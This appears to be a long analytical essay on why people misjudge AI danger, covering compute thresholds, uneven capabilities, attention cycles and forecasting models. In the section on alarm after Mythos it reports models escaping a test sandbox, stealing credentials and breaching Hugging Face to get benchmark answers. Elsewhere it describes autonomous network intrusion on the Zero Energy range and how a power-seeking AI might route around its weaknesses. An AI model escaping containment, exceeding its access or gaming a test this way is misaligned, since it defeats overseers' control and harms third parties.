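AI research may also have a different bottleneck. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models research progress as proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labor includes work done by AI. With the same computing power, 2.8 times as much labor would raise progress by 76%, and progress would keep rising without limit as labor grew. METR attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli argues that the share falls below half once the model includes the extra computing power a company would buy to supply its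 faster researchers. That estimate depends on the assumed purchases, but even a share below half could matter more for danger than the number of new apps.

### Training compute as a warning sign

Governments also judge models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. A developer can estimate this number before training starts, but can test for dangerous abilities only once there is a model. California's SB 53, as signed in 2025, and the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, both use training compute, but they set different thresholds and differ in what they count.

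| | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations |
| What counts | The original training run, plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | All training before release, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data |
| What crossing it means | The model is a "frontier model" | The law presumes the model poses systemic risk, though the developer can contest this |
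| Models below it | Outside the definition | The European Commission can still designate a model with comparable capabilities |

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that outside estimates had typically been too high. The figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training, as backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*, so it broadly matches what California counts. Outsiders had overestimated training compute before. Willison (2025) posted a correction in which Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10²⁶ model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

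Some of the models trained with less than 10²⁶ operations had advanced the frontier of AI capability, so SB 53's definition misses models that were among the best in the world. It may still cover the most capable ones, because "most" leaves room for Mythos and Fable to have used more, as a reply to backslashN points out. A single model over the limit would make Anthropic a frontier developer under SB 53, but the law's duty to publish a report before releasing a new model would still not apply to models under the limit.

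A compute trigger misses such models because developers keep getting more capability from the same number of operations. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by two-thirds each year. A model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after. Lowering California's trigger to the EU's level would solve the problem for only about two years.

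Anthropic has recommended that lower limit since June, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. In the report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish warned that a 10²⁶ FLOP limit used alone could miss capable models, and said it had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside the rules. He also said the change might affect Anthropic more than most developers, because Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently. This makes the proposal look less self-serving. But a lower limit would also catch more large but harmless models, and a regulator who treated them all as dangerous would overestimate the risk.

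News that a model took less compute to train than expected should usually increase concern, though it might seem reassuring. The model is just as capable, and more people can afford to build one like it. backslashN worries that this undermines proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, since someone might be able to train a dangerous model on a cluster too small to monitor. How soon that could happen depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require, which outsiders still have to guess for the strongest models.

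Developers have proposed another indicator, pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies agree on loss levels they would not go below until they could monitor AI behavior better. Kaplan sees advantages in this but points out that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore make a model much better at both without changing its pretraining loss.

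### General scores and specific dangers

Many people follow AI progress through a single score that combines many benchmarks. Any faults in those benchmarks carry over into the combined score. Averaging also hides changes in the abilities that matter most for a particular danger. If a score averages ten tests and one of them measures hacking, a model that improves from 40% to 90% on hacking gains only five points overall. The same overall gain could also come from harmless improvements on the other nine tests, such as better essays and more reliable arithmetic.

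Epoch AI keeps a separate index of cyber capabilities. In October 2026, its *Data Insights* reported that the best open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, was 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models on that index. For someone worried about criminals running a model without safeguards, the cyber index is more useful than a general ranking.

Evaluators can also test a danger more directly by simulating large parts of an attack, a method described in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers. For biological weapons, for example, they could ask one group of novices to carry out a simulated version of the main steps with a model's help and another group to do so without it. If 10% succeeded alone and 30% succeeded with the model, the model would have tripled the success rate. A biology exam cannot measure this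 effect, because the hard part of an attack may be laboratory work that the exam leaves out. The simulation still has to resemble a real attack, and results from novices may be a poor guide to what a trained biologist could do with the same model.

Even a good measure of hacking ability does not measure harm. Epoch AI also found in October that US adults were no more likely to face cyber incidents than in June, when Claude Fable 5 launched, which is some evidence against a sudden wave of AI-assisted crime. But Fable 5's safeguards kept most users from using its hacking abilities, and a survey of ordinary adults would probably miss a rare attack on a power grid or a government network.

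## Uneven abilities and the dismissal of danger

Even when a sound test shows that an AI system has a dangerous ability, people who have watched the system make silly mistakes may not worry. AI systems have jagged capability, meaning they are very strong at some tasks and weak at others that people find easy. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) gives the example of ChatGPT, which passed a business school course in operations management but miscounted the r's in "strawberry".

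Human abilities tend to go together. Someone who can't add fractions almost certainly can't do calculus, so failure at an easy task is good evidence of failure at a harder one. An AI system's failure at an easy task is much weaker evidence that it will fail at a harder one.

When a system's abilities are uneven, failing an easy task is weaker evidence that it lacks a dangerous ability. Suppose an employer thinks there is a 50% chance that a job applicant could break into a company's network, and gives the applicant an easy logic puzzle. If 2% of capable hackers and 40% of other people fail the puzzle, then by Bayes' rule, failing it lowers the chance that the applicant is a capable hacker to about 5%. Now suppose the applicant is an AI system, and that 30% of systems that can hack fail the puzzle, compared with 45% of those that can't. Failing then lowers the chance from 50% to only 40%.

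With these invented figures, an observer who judged the AI system by the human figures would put the probability at about an eighth of what the evidence supports. If perceived danger fell in proportion, it would be about three doublings too low. With danger doubling every four months, the observer would have a year less warning.

### Two tests of GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is a good current example. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, reports that the model, at its maximum effort setting, had a "hallucination rate" of 59% on AA-Omniscience, the firm's test of factual knowledge. This means that when the model did not know the right answer, it guessed 59% of the time instead of admitting it.

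The 59% is the share of wrong guesses among the questions the model did not answer correctly. If it answered 60 questions out of 100 correctly, it would have guessed wrongly on about 24 and declined to answer the other 16. Only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly.

The test has 3,000 private questions with open answers, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. The model gets one attempt at each and cannot use tools, so it cannot look anything up. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that models had mostly mastered, so the remaining ones are not easy. GPT-6.2 Astra often failed at the easy task of saying "I don't know".

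The UK AI Security Institute tested the same model on Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network it has built. The institute's earlier networks contained a weak path for models to find. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Zero Energy had none. The institute spent five months building and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defense agency, reviewed the design.

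| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

With no human help, the models came up with theories about the network, tested them, and wrote or fixed the software they needed. The institute had seen nothing like this on its earlier networks. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

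However, the conditions favored the attacker. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the institute turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what the public versions would do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Twelve runs is also a small sample. A model with a true success rate of 78% would still succeed in all 12 about one time in 20.

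The two results may be less contradictory than they look. When it launched the factual test, Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that models should never make up facts, but that trying things that might fail is useful in work such as coding. Hacking is similar, because an attacker can see whether a guess worked. A model that readily tries things could therefore do worse in a quiz without tools and better in an unguarded network, though neither test checked this explanation.

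### How people generalize from AI's mistakes

Several experiments have measured what people infer from an AI system's answers. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then showed each person how the model had answered a different question and asked for a new estimate. They collected 18,972 such pairs of estimates, with questions from 79 tasks ranging from law to logic puzzles.

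For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one did not change people's minds about the other. When people did update, mistakes mattered more than successes. A statistical model trained on the responses predicted that people would revise their belief 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. For example, people would trust a model less on chemistry after it got an easy question about color wrong, but a right answer would do little to raise their trust.

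In a smaller test with chemistry and logic questions, the researchers did not tell people whether each answer came from a human or an AI. People's predictions fit humans better. When people were confident that the next answer would be right, humans got it right more often than AI models did.

Dreyfuss and Raux tested the role of difficulty directly. They gave 414 school mathematics problems to ChatGPT 3.5, which got 82% right, compared with 67% for people. ChatGPT was no more likely to fail the problems that people found hard. The researchers then asked 911 participants to predict ChatGPT's performance and 222 to predict a randomly chosen person's, paying them for accuracy.

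Participants expected ChatGPT to struggle with problems that people find hard, although the effect was about half as strong as when they predicted a person's performance. They lowered their estimates more after seeing ChatGPT fail an easy problem than a hard one. Dreyfuss and Raux call this "human projection".

In their field experiment, parents and expectant parents saw real conversations in which Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice, had misunderstood the question. One group of 451 saw understandable mistakes, such as advice on where to install a car seat when the user had asked which brand to buy. Another group of 454 saw stranger ones, comparable to answering the same question with advice on baby food. Other parents had rated both kinds of answer equally useless, but the strange ones lowered trust by 75% more. After seeing the strange answers, 39% of people chose a link to the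 chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the other group.

Dewey was highly accurate overall, so the people who turned away rejected a good system. People who give up on AI after a ridiculous answer also stop seeing what it can do, so their estimate of its abilities may not change as the systems improve.

Projection can also make people overestimate AI. In Dreyfuss and Raux's mathematics experiment, success on a hard problem raised people's estimates more than success on an easy one. In another experiment, their participants chose 60 times whether to give a task to a human or an AI, and saw the result each time. Humans were better at the easy tasks and the AI at the hard ones. When the AI had a name and a chatty style, 34% of participants ended up giving it both kinds of task, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box". Vafa and colleagues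 likewise found that large models could give people false confidence. Of the eight models they tested, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best when mistakes and successes counted equally. It matched them worst when mistakes counted much more than successes, though the differences between models were then small.

*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) also found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they are not. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) describes a related error, "self-projection", in which people expect an AI to make the choices they would make. This error could lead people to worry too little about a capable system that is willing to do things no ordinary person would.

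In the main experiments, paid volunteers answered questions about quizzes and chatbots, and the models were from 2023 or earlier. People who now use AI every day may have learned to expect odd mistakes.

### The reception of "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which became a popular argument that AI was weaker than its developers claimed. The researchers tested reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, on four kinds of puzzle that they could make harder one step at a time. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one.

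The models solved small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero as the puzzles grew. As accuracy neared zero, they also began to reason less, although they had room to write more. Giving them the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi barely helped.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, publicized the result in a newsletter post titled *A knockout blow for LLMs?* and in a newspaper column. Marcus argued that systems that fail at a puzzle children can solve are not a direct route to artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at nearly everything. A reader could easily extend the argument:

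fails a puzzle → cannot reason → will not reach general intelligence → is not dangerous

The Apple paper is about reasoning and makes no claim about danger. Marcus did not dismiss the danger either, and has called for AI regulation. But someone who had only heard about dangerous AI as a future superintelligence might go from "AI reasons poorly" to "AI is not dangerous" without noticing. That inference is wrong because a system can do serious harm without general intelligence.

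*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply by Alex Lawsen with Anthropic's Claude Opus as co-author, disputed the first step too. It pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles the models failed had no solution. It also argued that long Tower of Hanoi solutions ran into the limit on how much a model could write. When asked for a short program that would solve the puzzle with 15 disks, models did well.

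Lawsen later said that the reply had begun as a joke and contained mistakes. A more careful replication, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), supported parts of both positions. Models solved river-crossing puzzles with more than 100 pairs of travelers once the researchers used only solvable versions. But they still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, and the writing limit did not fully explain why.

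Accuracy can also collapse suddenly without a sudden loss of reasoning ability. A Tower of Hanoi puzzle with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time and never corrects a mistake, it will solve the puzzle 88% of the time with 7 disks (127 moves), 36% of the time with 10 disks (1,023 moves), and practically never with 15 disks (32,767 moves). This calculation is simplified, and it doesn't explain why the systems began to reason less.

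The study found a real weakness in the models of early 2025, but it was a poor forecast. The next month, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and a later version of Claude, one of the model families in the study, has since helped prove the Riemann hypothesis.

### When a weak spot limits the danger

People who dismiss AI because of its mistakes are sometimes right. If a harmful task has n steps that must all succeed, and the system completes each with probability p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance of success is

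p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

Suppose an attack has five steps, and a system has a 95% chance of completing each of the first four but only a 5% chance of completing the fifth. The system will complete the whole attack about 4% of the time. Perfecting the first four steps would raise this only to 5%. For such an attack, the system's weakest ability is a better guide to the danger than its most impressive one.

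The weak step protects people only if nobody can get around it. If failed attempts cost nothing, the attacker can keep trying, and a person or a specialized tool may be able to do what the system cannot:

| How the attacker handles the weak step | Chance the attack succeeds |
|---|---|
| The system tries once | 4% |
| The system tries up to 20 times | 52% |
| A skilled person does it, with an 80% chance of success | 65% |
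| A new model does it as well as the other steps | 77% |

The last row also shows why a weak spot can make danger rise suddenly. As long as one step fails, progress on the other four hardly changes the result, so an observer who counts successful attacks sees almost none of that progress. Once a new model can do the fifth step, the success rate rises 19-fold. The jump on Zero Energy, from no successes with GPT-5.6 Sol to success in every finished run with GPT-6 Astra, would fit this pattern, but the published results don't show which abilities improved.

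Sometimes one strong ability is enough to make a system dangerous. If an attacker can try several independent routes and needs only one to succeed, the earlier formula for repeated attempts applies, with a separate probability for each route. A system with a 60% chance of success on one route and 1% on each of four others has an overall chance of 1 − 0.4 × 0.99⁴, or about 62%, although its average across the five is only 13%.

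The Zero Energy runs are strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra is reliable enough to carry out a long attack, even though it guesses at facts elsewhere. If breaking in took 20 steps that all had to succeed, the model would need to complete each step almost 99% of the time, counting retries, to succeed overall even 78% of the time.

Unreliability could matter more in a defended network, where mistakes can give an intruder away. If a security team has a 10% chance of noticing each failed attempt and the model makes 20 of them along the way, the model would escape notice only 12% of the time. A system that guesses freely could therefore be much less dangerous to a company with good monitoring than the test implies, but still very dangerous to a company with none.

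Larger disasters require more steps. An AI system that tried to take power from people might have to hack, raise money, persuade allies and keep a plan secret for months, so a lasting weakness in any of these could stop it. But the system could choose plans that avoid its weaknesses, or pay people to do what it cannot.

### What officials and voters conclude

Little direct evidence shows that AI's uneven abilities change how dangerous officials or voters think it is. The experiments measured whether people expected correct answers, trusted a chatbot or gave it work. None measured how much harm people thought AI could do, and none included policymakers.

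Seeing AI make mistakes could make people either less or more worried about its dangers. A voter who sees a chatbot invent a court case may decide that AI is too stupid to threaten anyone. Another who sees the same mistake may decide that AI is too unreliable to put in charge of hospitals or weapons. Researchers could not distinguish these two voters with a survey that asked only whether people trusted AI.

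Officials with technical advice may also give more weight to a system's strongest ability. After the Zero Energy results, the National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to reassess their resilience immediately, according to Constantin. But the agency had reviewed the network's design and knew how hard it was to break into, so its response is a poor guide to how a legislator would react.

In Dreyfuss and Raux's model of an improving technology, people assume that AI finds the same tasks hard as humans do. They adopt it too late, because its failures at tasks humans find easy put them off, and then use it too widely, even where humans are better. If beliefs about danger follow the same course, perceived danger would stay too low for a long time and then overshoot. A forecaster could represent this with a bias m that starts below 1 and rises above 1 after a striking success, but no study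 has yet measured either value.

A direct test would be simple. Researchers could show one group of voters or legislative staff the Zero Energy result, and show another group the same result along with a few absurd mistakes by the same model. They would then ask both groups how much harm the model could do and which safeguards they would support.

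## Swings in attention, from hype to perceived plateau

Perceived danger also depends on how much people think about AI. A legislator who read about the Zero Energy test in December may have moved on to taxes by spring, even though the models will be no less capable. Since 2023, measured AI capability has risen fairly steadily, while attention to AI and its risks has surged and faded.

### Why attention fades while a problem remains

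In *Up and down with ecology*, the economist Anthony Downs (1972) argued that Americans' sense of crisis follows a cycle of rising interest and then boredom more closely than it follows actual conditions. At first, only experts and interest groups worry about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, who are also confident that someone can fix the problem soon. People gradually learn how much a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from the problem's causes. Some get discouraged, some avoid thinking about it, others get bored, and a newer issue takes its place.

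After that, the problem gets only occasional bursts of attention. It still gets more attention than it did before the cycle began, partly because the agencies and programs that governments create at the peak usually survive.

Downs thought a problem was likely to go through this cycle if most people did not suffer from it, if a majority or a powerful minority benefited from its causes, and if it was not exciting in itself. The danger from AI fits the first two conditions well but the third only some of the time, because a rogue model makes a good news story even though most safety tests don't.

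Downs thought that problems such as poverty were usually at their worst before the public noticed them. The danger from AI may instead keep growing, in which case it will be greater after people lose interest than at the height of their alarm.

The better-known hype cycle, from the consulting firm Gartner, describes expectations of a technology rather than concern about a problem. Expectations climb to a "Peak of Inflated Expectations", fall into a "Trough of Disillusionment" when products disappoint, and recover as the technology becomes useful. Downs's cycle, by contrast, ends with the problem still largely unsolved.

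*A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact* (2014) describes Gartner's curve as the sum of two others, a bell-shaped curve of early expectations, B(t), and an S-shaped curve of technical maturity, M(t):

V(t) = B(t) + M(t).

Visibility V falls whenever B falls faster than M rises. A trough is therefore compatible with steady technical progress.

The evidence for the hype cycle is weak. Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, compared Gartner's treatment of three energy technologies with counts of news articles and searches. They strongly criticized the method and urged Gartner to base it on a mathematical model. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for the pattern in Gartner's own data and found inconsistencies. In the hype cycle's favor, *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence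 Applications* (2025) cites an analysis by Kaivo-Oja in which most of 151 technologies went through all five of Gartner's stages, though generative AI was not among them. A forecaster can reasonably use the idea that expectations overshoot, but should not rely on Gartner's chart to predict when they will fall or recover.

### Attention and capability since 2023

The table compares METR's estimates of the longest task AI could complete half the time with two measures of attention. The Pew Research Center asks US adults whether they are more concerned than excited about AI. Stanford University's AI Index counts mentions of AI in legislative proceedings across 75 countries.

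| Date | Longest task (approximate) | More concerned than excited | Legislative mentions that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | 5 minutes | 52% | 1,557 |
| August 2024 | 20 minutes | 51% | 1,889 |
| June 2025 | 1.5 hours | 50% | – |

Concern had jumped from 38% in December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release. It then stayed almost flat while the task length grew about 18-fold. Legislators' mentions of AI rose 21% from 2023 to 2024, far more slowly than the task length.

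Neither measure tracks perceived danger well. Someone who was already more concerned than excited in 2023 could become terrified without changing the Pew figure. Legislators who mention AI may be praising it. Counts of news stories and searches share this second weakness, because an article about AI recipes adds as much to the total as one about AI cyberattacks.

International summits roughly show what governments were paying attention to. At the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. France called the February 2025 meeting in Paris the AI Action Summit. The summit's final statement listed six priorities, none of them catastrophic risk, though "safe" was one of seven adjectives in the second. India called its February 2026 meeting in New Delhi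 the AI Impact Summit, organized it around "People, Planet and Progress", and assigned one of seven working groups to safe and trusted AI.

Official statements thus shifted their focus from catastrophe toward economic and social benefits just as AI progress sped up. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its capability index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, between the Bletchley and Paris summits. Anthropic's staff started using Mythos Preview in the month of the New Delhi summit.

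The change in language partly reflects the hosts' priorities, since France wanted investment and India wanted wider access to AI. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the Paris statement, and the British government complained that it did not sufficiently address national security.

Some institutions outlasted the attention that led to their creation, as Downs would have expected. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute around the time of the Bletchley summit. The institute, by then renamed the AI Security Institute, ran the Zero Energy test three years later.

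### The disappointment over GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, more than two years after GPT-4. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had compared using it to talking to a PhD-level expert on any subject. On the first day, the software that chose which version of the model answered each question broke down, so many people got worse answers than they should have. Others were angry that OpenAI had removed an older model they liked, and the company soon restored it for paying subscribers. Within a week, Cal Newport asked in *The New Yorker* whether AI might not get much better.

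Other commentary that month added to the impression of a plateau. Gartner (2025) had put AI agents at the peak of inflated expectations two days before the launch, and BigDATAwire (2025) reported that generative AI was now in Gartner's trough of disillusionment. Disappointment can also reinforce itself, and *Opinion formation dynamics* (2018) uses a model of social influence to explain how unmet expectations can lead to sudden collective disillusionment.

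Measured progress had continued. METR estimated at launch that GPT-5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people about 2 hours and 17 minutes, compared with about an hour and a half for OpenAI's o3, released less than four months earlier. At that rate, task length doubles about every six months, slightly faster than the long-run trend.

Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, gives a more complicated picture. Globaia explains that the scale is arbitrary, with GPT-5 fixed at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. The last column below converts each model's gain over the previous one in the table to a yearly rate.

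| Model | Release | Score | Points gained per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 23 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 13 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 | 14 |

Each gain was smaller than the last, so someone who had these scores in August 2025 could reasonably have suspected a slowdown. But the 90% confidence intervals for o1 and o3 are each about three points wide, as large as the gain from o3 to GPT-5, so the slowdown could easily have been noise. Epoch AI puts the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that do not reason before answering. A line rising 14 points a year from o1-mini's score reaches 149.3 on the day of GPT-5's launch, so GPT-5 was on trend. Three months later, Gemini 3 Pro was slightly above the trend.

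The number in GPT-5's name probably made the disappointment worse. It suggested a jump as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but OpenAI had already released much of the improvement in o1 and o3. Frequent releases make each step look small even when the total gain is large.

Some readers took GPT-5 as support for the view that AI is a "normal technology", which will change society gradually. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), the two computer scientists behind that view, wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that readers who had moved closer to their view because of GPT-5 might have misunderstood that view. Their case depends mainly on how slowly people and institutions adopt a technology, so one disappointing model adds little to it.

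### The alarm after Mythos

Attention to the dangers of AI returned in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. In June, the company published research showing that Claude wrote the large majority of the code added to its own codebase, and argued that the world lacked the tools to deliberately slow this kind of acceleration.

The next shock came when OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model had escaped from an isolated test environment and reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw. They then used stolen credentials to break into the AI company Hugging Face and get the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to the test.

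On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They called on Washington to back an international project to build tools, both technical and regulatory, for controlling the pace of automated AI research.

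In the statement, the signatories did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they were worried about where the technology was heading but did not want a pause. The statement is strong evidence of concern among people with unusually good information, but it does not show how many of their colleagues declined to sign or how worried the wider public was.

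The alarm can't be attributed to Mythos alone. The Hugging Face breach was the more recent shock, and the AI researcher David Krueger described a general uneasiness with many causes. Mythos, the automation of research and the breach all raised concern within four months, whereas a single event might have faded from the news.

As attention rose in the summer of 2026, people trying to judge whether this alarm was proportionate had less evidence than in 2025. A usable capability series had kept rising when the mood turned gloomy in August 2025, but the best-known series had since almost reached its limit. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) said that even its expanded set of tasks was nearly saturated, meaning that models could already do almost all of them. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR had published no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. Reviewers had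 also judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate.

Gartner (2026) reported in October that companies' concerns about generative AI had moved from what models could do to whether applications were reliable and worth the money. Only 17% of organizations had deployed AI agents. People can therefore be thinking a lot about AI in general but little about its most serious dangers.

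### Whether expectations were too high or too low

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, and events they predicted within six months typically took six to 18 months.

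| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
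| AI solves a major open mathematics problem | AI researchers, median: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd expected more progress than most forecasters on both benchmarks and still guessed far too low. He was unsure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. Cotra made a similar allowance in a forecast for the end of 2026, raising the estimated time horizon from just under 20 hours to 24. Claude Opus 4.6 was already halfway to that figure early that year.

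Todd chose the forecasts and did not apply one formal scoring rule to every group, which limits the exercise. Many of the misses also have the same cause. If AI progress speeds up once, forecasts about mathematics, coding and revenue can all be too low together, so five misses may amount to one or two independent mistakes. And after 18 months of unusually fast progress, anyone who habitually predicts fast progress will look more accurate than they are.

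Forecasters did better in other scoring exercises. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast in one survey was almost exactly right for FrontierMath, at 40% against an actual 40.7%. The median forecast was 20 points too low for Cybench, a hacking test that matters more for danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on short-term questions in an earlier tournament, which began in 2022, while educated members of the public did much worse. Todd's ranking of experts above superforecasters may therefore not last, but the public did poorly in both exercises.

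Some forecasts also overestimated the pace of progress. In *AI 2027*, Lifland and Kokotajlo's scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that quantitative progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised the figure to about 75%. Todd adds that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment so far.

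The record is good evidence that most people underestimated AI's capabilities in 2025 and 2026. It is much weaker evidence that they underestimated the danger, because nobody in these exercises forecast how much harm AI could do.

### When falling attention corrects an exaggeration

A fall in attention can make people's beliefs about AI more accurate. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) listed five prominent predictions as settled by September 2026, and four of them had failed. Two of the failed predictions were that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021 and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Someone who believed those predictions and then lost interest in AI would have been right to lower their expectations.

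The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI Hype* argues that real breakthroughs coexist with inflated company valuations and "AI washing", or exaggerating how much a product uses AI. GPT-5 is a similar case, since it was in line with the trend in AI progress but fell short of what Altman had led people to expect.

However, five predictions are a small sample, and the Ledger covers the loudest, which are likely to be extreme. A failed prediction may also have been only slightly early. One prediction the Ledger counts as a miss was that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, but by June 2026 Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code. That doesn't make the prediction correct, because Anthropic is far from typical, but a reader who dismissed the idea as hype in December 2025 would have been surprised within six months.

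People can also revise a belief that their experience gives them little reason to change. A manager who cancels a disappointing chatbot project has learned something about the chatbot's value to the company, but almost nothing about whether a stronger model could break into the company's network.

### Attention as a factor in a forecast

A forecaster can include attention by multiplying the evidence by it:

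P(t) = a(t) × E(t).

E(t) is the danger that a fully attentive person would infer from the available evidence, and a(t) is attention. When a is 1, people give the evidence its proper weight. When a is 1/4, they respond as if the danger were a quarter as large. Attention may rise above 1 after a frightening event.

Suppose the evidence is accurate, so that E equals true danger, which doubles every 4 months and so grows eightfold in a year. If attention halves every 6 months, perceived danger only doubles over that year. If attention halves every 3 months, perceived danger falls by half. In general, perceived danger falls whenever attention halves faster than true danger doubles.

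The timing of a trough in attention also matters. In the earlier example, the regulator's trigger threshold is three doublings below the critical level. Attention could fall to a quarter of normal just as danger reaches that threshold, stay there for 6 months and then recover.

| Danger doubles every | Warning time with full attention | Delay from the trough | Warning time left |
|---|---|---|---|
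| 12 months | 36 months | 6 months | 30 months |
| 4 months | 12 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2 months | 6 months | 4 months | 2 months |

The trough in attention shortens the warning time by a sixth when progress is slow, but by half or more when it is fast. In the last row, danger grows so quickly that it sets off the alarm before attention recovers, but by then only two months remain. In the middle row, perceived danger quadruples at once when attention returns, even though true danger has risen smoothly. The regulator could easily mistake this jump for a sudden leap in what AI can do.

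Nobody has measured a(t) on this scale. If news coverage halves, attention may have fallen from 1 to 1/2, which leaves people underestimating the danger, or from 2 to 1, which corrects an earlier overestimate. A forecaster cannot tell these cases apart from counts of articles and searches, and so should run the model for both.

Multiplication may also be the wrong way to represent inattention. It implies that people's estimates of danger fall when they stop thinking about AI, but concern in the Pew surveys barely changed between 2023 and 2025. People may instead keep their old beliefs and take in new evidence more slowly. A forecaster can represent this by putting attention into the earlier equation for gradual updating:

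dP/dt = a(E − P)/τ.

Cutting attention to a quarter lengthens the adjustment time from its normal 6 months to 24. If danger doubles every 4 months and the inattention lasts, the ratio of perceived to true danger gradually falls from 49% to 19%. Surveys would not show concern falling during that time, because perceived danger would still be rising, but more slowly than true danger.

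## Getting used to repeated incidents

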